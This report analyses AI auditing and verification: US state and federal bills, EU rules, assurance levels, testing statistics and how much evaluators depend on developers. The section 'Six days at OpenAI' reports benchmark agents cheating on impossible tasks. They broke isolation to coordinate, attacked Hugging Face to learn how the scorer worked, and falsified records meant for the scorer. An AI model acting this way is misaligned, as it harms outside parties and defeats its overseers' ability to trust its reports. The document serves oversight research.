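Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard "identified" under the law is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. Suppose a Californian retailer sues Larkfield after the refund fraud. Larkfield could point to its audit as evidence of care, and the retailer could reply that the audit covered an agent with a £50 limit, while the retailer's agent had a £2,000 limit. The law refers to an audit having taken place, whether or not the company passed, so the retailer could presumably also use a bad result.

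The first version offered developers much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. This resembled Ball's proposal but protected developers less. A later version replaced this scheme with a state commission that would set minimum and advanced standards, but the legislature removed the commission too in August.

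Dropping the presumption was good for injured people, who could otherwise have lost a case because of a certificate they had never seen. But it removed the strongest reason for a developer to volunteer for an audit. The only remaining reason is that an audit might impress a jury or a customer, and companies can already buy AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for that.

The law also leaves room for capture. The agency must set up working groups to help identify standards, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. Competitors may stop one another from writing their own products into a standard, but they share an interest in keeping it easy to meet. The agency is supposed to consult consumer groups and unions "as appropriate", but it doesn't have to include them in the working groups.

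### The dispute over SB 813

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, opposed the bill even after the August amendments. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, the group called the scheme premature because California hasn't decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what the audit should examine (Business Software Alliance, 2026). It also complained that an IVO needs no minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of its methods, and that California might diverge from international standards.

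The alliance's most technical objection, and one of its best, is that the bill gives "identified" standards a role in court without saying who identifies them or how. The alliance feared that companies would buy audits defensively, making a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. It asked for a clause saying that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. The signed law establishes only that failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability, so judges will have to settle the other questions.

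The supporters had made their case in July, when the bill still contained the commission. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that there are no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that the lack of standards gets harder to defend as the systems grow more capable. According to the staff analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), lawmakers had put independent audits into several earlier bills, including SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, but none of these audit provisions had become law by July 2026. The analysis suggests that the main obstacle was the absence of rules on who may audit and how. It quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups opposed AB 1405 partly because the AI auditing trade was "virtually non-existent".

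Together, the industry's objections could postpone audits forever. If the state can't require audits because there are no qualified auditors, and can't set qualifications because nobody requires audits, neither will happen. SB 813 is a sensible way to break this deadlock, since it puts little burden on developers and gives the state some experience before it requires anything. But the alliance is right that a state designation will impress customers despite any disclaimers, so a careless agency could do harm by designating weak firms. The law allows the agency to prevent this by setting strict criteria, but doesn't require it to.

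The alliance would prefer to require risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk uses. These may make companies more careful, but they don't help a retailer that wants a third party to check a vendor's claims.

The bill's supporters have interests too. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, sponsored it, and Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, supported it. TechNet opposed the bill, warning of a patchwork of state schemes and citing a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Sen. Jerry McNerney's answer, in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, is that California has to lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to act.

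### A register of auditors

AB 1405 is the stricter of the two California laws, although it applies only to auditors. From 2029, the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An AIUC-1 audit of Larkfield might count when it examines privacy controls that California requires, but probably not when it checks for invented refund policies.

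To register, an auditor lists its accreditations, describes its services in up to 500 words and explains its procedures, with trade secrets removed. It doesn't have to pass a test of competence. The duties after registration are more demanding. The auditor's report to the client must describe the scope, the evidence for the results and any gaps in the access it received. The auditor must also keep its records for at least ten years, while the requirement for Trustwave's papers on Heartland was three.

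The law forbids auditors from evaluating anything they materially designed, built or operated for the client. AIUC's staff would probably break this rule if they built a filter for Larkfield and then tested it in a covered audit. Auditors can still give advice, because the law requires them to suggest fixes for the problems they find.

The rules on changing jobs are weaker than in an earlier version, which barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The final rules only bar them from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as their part is over. A firm also can't assign someone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

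Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, and the law protects an auditor's employees when they do. These reporting provisions are a useful addition, given how the accusations against Delve came to light. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

But the state treats licensed accountants as meeting the law's rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but it relies on the same professional standards that accountants allegedly ignored when they signed Delve's reports. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed an earlier version of this bill as well.

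### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor. The governor signed the law on 6 July according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. From 2028, developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the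 act, which includes following their own framework.

The law lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but sets no level of safety, which limits what a good audit report can mean. Suppose a framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release, and the developer runs one short, easy test. If the framework doesn't say how thorough the test must be, the auditor may have to report that the developer kept its promise. An auditor can find that a developer broke its promises, but has no clear authority to report that the promises were too weak.

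The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no agency approves the choice. As in California, payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an accounting firm could audit a developer that also buys millions of dollars of consulting from it. The law requires "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor has it.

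The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, which protects secrets but makes it harder to reconstruct the audit later. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted version under the audit provisions, so the developer decides, within limits, what its regulators see.

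Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour. Bad publicity may cost it more, since the public can read at least part of the report.

The law firm Cooley warns developers that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit process. Such evidence would help injured people, who would otherwise struggle to find out what a developer knew. But the risk of disclosure also gives developers a reason to prefer an auditor who writes vaguely, and the law lets them choose the auditor.

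### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill goes furthest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first published a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, he wanted to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). No later vote is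 known.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two levels of checking. Frontier developers that have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years count as "large" and would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Those that have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period count as "very large" and would also have to retain an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

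These IVOs would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which the auditors in Illinois don't have to do. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $2 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes easily. At 10%, the expected loss is $200 billion, which equals the benefits, so the model fails. Experts can disagree about such a probability by more than a factor of ten, so an IVO could often defend either passing or failing a model. A developer choosing between IVOs would have good reason to look for one that tends to give lower estimates of risk.

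Several provisions address failures seen in older schemes. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get an awkward finding removed. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it, so a pass wouldn't stand for a year after a model had changed. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This could work like Gujarat's back-checks, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the work or specify how often the government should order it.

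An IVO would also have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Like Gujarat's regulator, the Secretary could act on an honest report, in this case by suspending the model's development or use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office puts the penalty for violating a suspension order at up to $10 million a day per violation.

The bill's protection against a race to the bottom is similar to Hadfield and Clark's. An IVO would lose its licence if models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a reason to document the problems they find. The threat of losing a licence would be weaker if only one or two IVOs had the staff to assess the largest developers, because the government might not want to close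 one. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

The developer would still choose its IVO. The bill forbids payment by result for the yearly audits, but its section on IVOs has no such rule and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. Those regulations could also ban payment by result for IVOs, and would be seriously incomplete if they didn't.

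### Immunity for the verifier

The most questionable part of the FRONTIER Act protects IVOs from lawsuits. If a model assessed by a licensed IVO caused a catastrophe, people could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion in property could not sue even if the IVO had deliberately ignored the danger.

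Capping an IVO's liability would solve the problem used to justify immunity and still leave the IVO with something to lose. The argument for immunity is that no verifier could pay for a catastrophe. If each IVO risked a claim of billions of dollars, insurers might refuse to cover it and competent firms might stay away. The judge in the Heartland case accepted a similar argument for limiting Trustwave's liability to its fees. If the law capped claims at $50 million and a careless IVO had a 5% chance of having to pay that much, it would face an expected loss of $2.5 million in court, compared with nothing under the bill.

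The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting material facts in their reports, but it sets fines only for developers. Lying to a federal official is already a crime, so the worst cases would still be punishable. An IVO that was merely careless would risk only its licence and its reputation. Very few developers are large enough to need an IVO, and reputation is a weak safeguard for a verifier with so few clients.

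### What would happen to the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors' summary lists the Illinois law and the frontier laws of California and New York among its targets. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the Illinois audit requirement could end before the first audit took place. The Act would be less likely to override California's SB 813 because that bill imposes no duties on developers, though a court might disagree.

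Illinois anticipated a federal law differently. Its statute lets the state accept compliance with federal rules in place of compliance with its own, provided the federal rules require outside audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Companies could then avoid duplicate audits, but the state's requirement would still apply if the federal one were weaker.

### Europe's outside assessors

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the developer's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers, can trigger an investigation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model.

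An assessor who works for the Commission has no reason to fear losing the developer as a client. But the Commission decides when to evaluate a model, and the Act doesn't require regular checks, so a developer might go years without one. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly fills the gap. Developers that sign it promise to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, but they choose those evaluators themselves. They can also skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

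National authorities approve private assessors, called notified bodies, to check the few high-risk systems that need outside assessment, such as some facial recognition systems. The developer can usually choose any notified body, which allows the same verifier shopping as in other schemes where the auditee pays. When the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority assesses it instead.

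### What the developers want

Two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI sees the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the start of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Yet OpenAI also belongs to the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed California's SB 813, which was milder than the Illinois bill and its outside audits. The group's position may not be OpenAI's, since trade groups don't always speak for every member.

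In 2024 Anthropic expected that the law would eventually require outside testing, but thought it too early to say what the tests should be. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other risks worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

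Under the framework Anthropic published with Amodei's essay, an evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer and would get access to its most capable models and its unredacted risk report. In a published review, the evaluator would then say whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions. It could generally publish anything else that wasn't confidential, including complaints about how the developer had treated it. Anthropic also suggested licensing evaluators and paying them from public or pooled funds.

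These proposals would help Anthropic in some ways. It already employs large safety teams, so compulsory testing might burden its rivals more, and one of its co-founders has a stake in AIUC, a potential certifier. But Anthropic also proposes letting its evaluator publish disagreements with it, which a company looking for an easy audit would be unlikely to do. The Illinois law requires the auditor to explain where a developer departed from the rules, but doesn't require the auditor to check whether the developer's own estimate of the danger is right.

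## What can an outside verifier establish about a frontier developer?

An auditor can check a developer's risk estimate only to the extent that the developer gives access to its systems and records. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much access the auditor gets and how much the auditor has to take on trust. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from AAL-1, an audit that takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says, to AAL-4, an audit that should reach the right answer even if the company is trying to cheat.

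The authors with a stake in deeper audits include staff of AIUC, Fathom, UL Solutions and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to the paper, listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of sending requests to versions of one system, with some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
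| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the workings of key systems, with logs, decision records and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
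| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Tricks that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer says it tested a new model before release and found that the model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon. An AAL-1 auditor would read the developer's report and test the model with its own questions. It would notice if the model gave dangerous answers to standard tests, but it would mostly have to trust the developer about everything else. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the developer's tests, look for signs that the developer had reported only favorable results, and confirm that customers get the same model the developer tested.

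At AAL-3, auditors would follow training runs as they happened and track how the company used its computing hardware, so they would probably notice a second, undeclared model. At AAL-4, they would also inspect the hardware and the logging tools, so they should catch even a company that forged its records.

An AAL-2 audit depends heavily on which systems the auditor samples. If one of a developer's 200 internal systems lacks proper safeguards and the auditor examines 20 at random, there is a 90% chance that the sample excludes it. That chance rises if the developer helps choose the 20.

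Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their summary describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, while the body of the paper calls AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and only AAL-4 infeasible. One technical obstacle is that an auditor can't rule out a hidden training run without a reliable account of what the company's chips have been doing, and nobody yet knows how to produce one well. AAL-4 also needs logs that the company can't alter and ways to detect tampering with the chips themselves. Researchers have tried out software that lets a verifier test a model while protecting both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

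AAL-3 also has organisational requirements: several accredited auditors on multi-year contracts, an oversight body that reads their unredacted reports, and payment from someone other than the developer. The paper's guess in January 2026 was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

Even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy someone who believes the company will exploit every chance to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would start from that belief. A retailer buying an AI agent to handle refunds can accept much less assurance.

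### A true finding about the wrong system

An accurate audit can still mislead readers if it covers only some of a developer's systems. A frontier developer has many models, including unreleased ones, special versions for large customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A clean report on the public chatbot doesn't cover an internal research agent that can change the company's code. Likewise, a company can protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had praised.

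Individually safe outputs can also be unsafe when combined. A model may refuse to write a complete attack program but write its five components for someone who asks for each in a separate conversation.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits should cover the whole company, including who makes safety decisions and what happens on its computers. Kalkar and colleagues would instead tie each finding to one version of a system in one setting, and wouldn't let a company apply it to a model family or brand. The first proposal serves a government worried about catastrophe, which has to know about the models that the company hasn't released, while the second serves Larkfield's retailer, which has to know about one agent with a £2,000 limit. Problems arise when a company shows one kind of finding to someone who needs the other.

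### What do 5,000 clean tests prove?

Suppose a verifier draws 5,000 requests at random from a realistic collection, sends them to a model, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^5,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The verifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 0.06% of such requests.

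The 0.06% failure rate is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But a popular model may receive a million similar requests a day, and at 0.06% it would fail 600 times a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the verifier would need three million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the verifier detects every failure. If the verifier made its 5,000 requests by rewording 50 originals, and the model responds the same way to every version of an original, the verifier has in effect run only 50 tests. The limit rises to about 6%, or 60,000 failures a day. If the requests are independent but the software that marks the answers catches only 80% of the failures, the limit is 0.075%, or 750 a day.

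These figures apply only to attacks and conditions like those tested. An attacker who finds a wording that works will reuse it and may publish it, so a weakness that random testing would almost never find can cause thousands of failures in a week. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

Tests of what a model can do are also much better at establishing danger than safety, because one success proves that the model has a dangerous ability, while a failure may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. A careful AAL-1 report therefore states that the verifier found no evidence of an ability in, for example, three weeks with a certain kind of access, though readers tend to remember this as a finding that the model lacks the ability.

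An evaluation's result can depend on its scoring rules. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR flagged the model's behaviour in some attempts. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from five to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so a certificate that reported only one would make the result look far more precise than the evidence supports.

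### Should the tests be public?

Anyone can judge whether a published test is hard enough, but the developer can also train its model to pass that test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies report scores on benchmarks of alignment (how far a model does what its makers intend), but outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

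Secret tests are harder to train for, but outsiders have to trust the verifier because they can't see whether the questions were trivial. If one verifier reports a failure rate of 2% for one model and a second verifier reports 5% for another, a buyer can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the tests. When developers choose their verifiers, secrecy also makes it easier for verifiers to sell undemanding tests.

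AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses both public and hidden prompts. Developers can practise on the public set, but the hidden set determines the score. Outsiders can see from the public prompts what kind of question the benchmark contains, and comparing results on the two sets can reveal whether a developer has trained for the test. If a model fails 10 of 1,000 practice prompts and 60 of 1,000 hidden ones, chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so either the developer has tuned the model to the practice set or the hidden prompts are harder.

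Outsiders can't tell which of these it is, and must trust the benchmark's owner to keep the two sets alike. Hidden prompts may not stay hidden, because when a verifier sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them and train on them. Brundage and colleagues want verifiers to have test environments that the developer can't monitor. Until those exist for full-sized models, verifiers have to keep writing new prompts, which makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

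### When does a finding go out of date?

An accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. The developer may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, relax a filter or give it access to a new tool. The limit of 0.06% applied to the version that the verifier tested, and the next version may be better or much worse. If a developer makes an important change every two weeks, a one-year certificate describes the current product for only the first two weeks.

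Auditing every version in full would be expensive but affordable. Twenty-six AAL-1 audits a year at $300,000 each would cost $7.8 million, or about 1.6% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Time is the bigger problem, since each audit takes at least a few weeks and would still be running when the next change arrived.

Brundage and colleagues would instead base the frequency of each check on how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, review its handling of each major release or serious incident soon afterwards, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. AIUC-1's quarterly tests partly achieve this, but a change made the day after a test could go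 unchecked until the next one.

Even well-staffed reviews of frontier developers can come out months after the date they cover. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risks from the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, and came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented outside investigation of a frontier developer concerns an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then attacked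 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, planned to spend two days investigating on OpenAI's premises. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again with a fuller set. They spent six days there in total. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back twice, but if the investigators had kept to the original plan, they would have published a report based on data they later found inadequate.

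OpenAI also set the scope, limiting the investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July. They couldn't examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. A regulator can learn a great deal from their report about what the agents did in one week of July, but not whether the same thing could happen again.

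The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to read, as well as about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Reading the messages and files alone, at one minute each, would have taken one person 146 eight-hour days. The three investigators had 18 working days between them, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

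The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) identifies the model that read the records as GPT-5.6 Sol. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood, called the effort a "slop-vestigation", and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised the use of flawed tools to make up for far too little human time. Using another developer's model would have removed the most serious concern, but OpenAI might have refused to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

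The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They believed the benchmark's scorer would read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify them, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The broad findings probably hold despite these problems, because the messages themselves show that the agents communicated and planned the attack, and the investigators published some of those messages. The counts and categories are less reliable because they depend on the AI's reading.

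METR took no fee for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. That is small compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR says it raised in the six months to August 2026. METR depends more on access, and its report says that it relies on good working relationships with developers. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They admit that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A paid verifier with only a handful of possible clients faces the same pressure over fees. METR's experience shows that giving up the fee removes only part of that pressure, because a verifier still needs access.

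### Evaluators with a desk at the laboratory

Six days is too short for an outside verifier to learn how a company makes decisions. On 18 September 2026, soon after promising to embed independent evaluators, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation.

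Embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people who make them. An AAL-1 auditor may interview key staff and read some documents about decisions on the system under review, but doesn't follow the work as it happens. If everyone ignored the company's release policy, the company would struggle to hide that from an evaluator working alongside its staff. But ordinary employees don't see everything, so this access falls short of AAL-3, which requires the authority to examine any system or decision. Anthropic has acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

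*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. By the paper's definition, this payment alone would keep the work below AAL-3, however much access Accenture had.

Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it helps businesses and governments adopt AI. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, their report could embarrass colleagues who use the product and advise clients on it. But Accenture has a reason to want flaws found, because it relies so heavily on Claude. It therefore has stronger reasons to tell Anthropic about problems than to tell the public.

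In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to be independent, which rules out equity in the company and financial or operational dependence on it. The update lists Accenture among the evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture, and Accenture uses Anthropic's tools on a large scale, so it is hard to see how the firm comfortably meets the independence criterion.

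METR comes closer. The same update announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are the hardest of the three for an embedded team to provide, because outsiders can't see what the team saw.

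Deep access creates a security risk because each verifier that holds a developer's secrets is another place from which they can be stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers have a legitimate reason to be careful about what information leaves their premises, but they can also use security as an excuse to withhold it.

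### Who decides what the public reads?

Developers have gradually given up some control over what verifiers publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, as METR disclosed at the top of its report. Such a requirement lets a company block a damaging report, so the evaluation puts little pressure on the company.

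For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, but it agreed from the start that METR could describe the main terms of the arrangement. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement lets outsiders know how much of the argument they can't see.

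METR had used the same kind of statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The statement has to be true, and only METR and the companies know whether it is.

Some agreements still gave the developer a veto. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it, under terms agreed before the October announcement. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes in response to its comments. They based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal report. There is no sign that Anthropic has ever used such a veto on METR, but an unused veto still matters because readers can't tell whether other reviews were blocked.

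*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team can publish its conclusions without a veto under the new arrangement. Anthropic can still demand redactions. The first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

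That is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, and faster progress is one of the dangers METR was studying. But Anthropic, the company under review, decided what was dangerous to publish, and it also had commercial reasons for secrecy. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds are missing.

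The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. An outsider can reasonably accept a competent verifier's summary of clear evidence, but if experts who have seen the evidence could reasonably disagree about it, the summary mostly reflects the verifier's judgement.

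Cotra, who was one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues that companies' safety claims are currently too vague to prove or disprove, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence instead of checking claims, and should publish as much of that evidence as they can. She argues that publication would let other scientists reach their own conclusions, let developers learn from one another, and make it easier to spot verifiers that are too friendly to their clients. On this view, it is too early to ask whether a frontier developer has "passed", because there is no agreed standard of safety. Cotra concedes that the report on OpenAI's agents fell short of the ideal, since it described the investigators' methods but left out the instructions they had given to the AI that did the reading.

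METR has publicly disagreed with developers despite limited publication. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both disagreements concern the developer's own assessment of the danger, which is where disagreement matters most. METR is a non-profit that takes no fees for such assessments, and Accenture has yet to publish anything comparable.

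## Which changes would make a certificate more believable?

METR can publish its disagreements with Anthropic partly because donors cover its costs, but donations couldn't pay for audits of every company that sells AI. Most of the money will have to come from those companies, though they don't have to choose who audits them.

### Developers pay and someone else chooses

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay a fee in advance into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex assessments. A fund administrator would collect the money, then choose and pay a verifier for each assessment. Neither developers nor verifiers could sit on the administrator's governing body.

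A verifier that wanted a job would submit a plan of what it would test and how. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject plans that lacked the necessary expertise or security, and only then compare prices. The developer could object if it documented a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't choose the verifier. The verifier would receive its fee in stages, for example when it had collected the data and when it delivered evidence that others could inspect. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable verdict or for a long list of failures.

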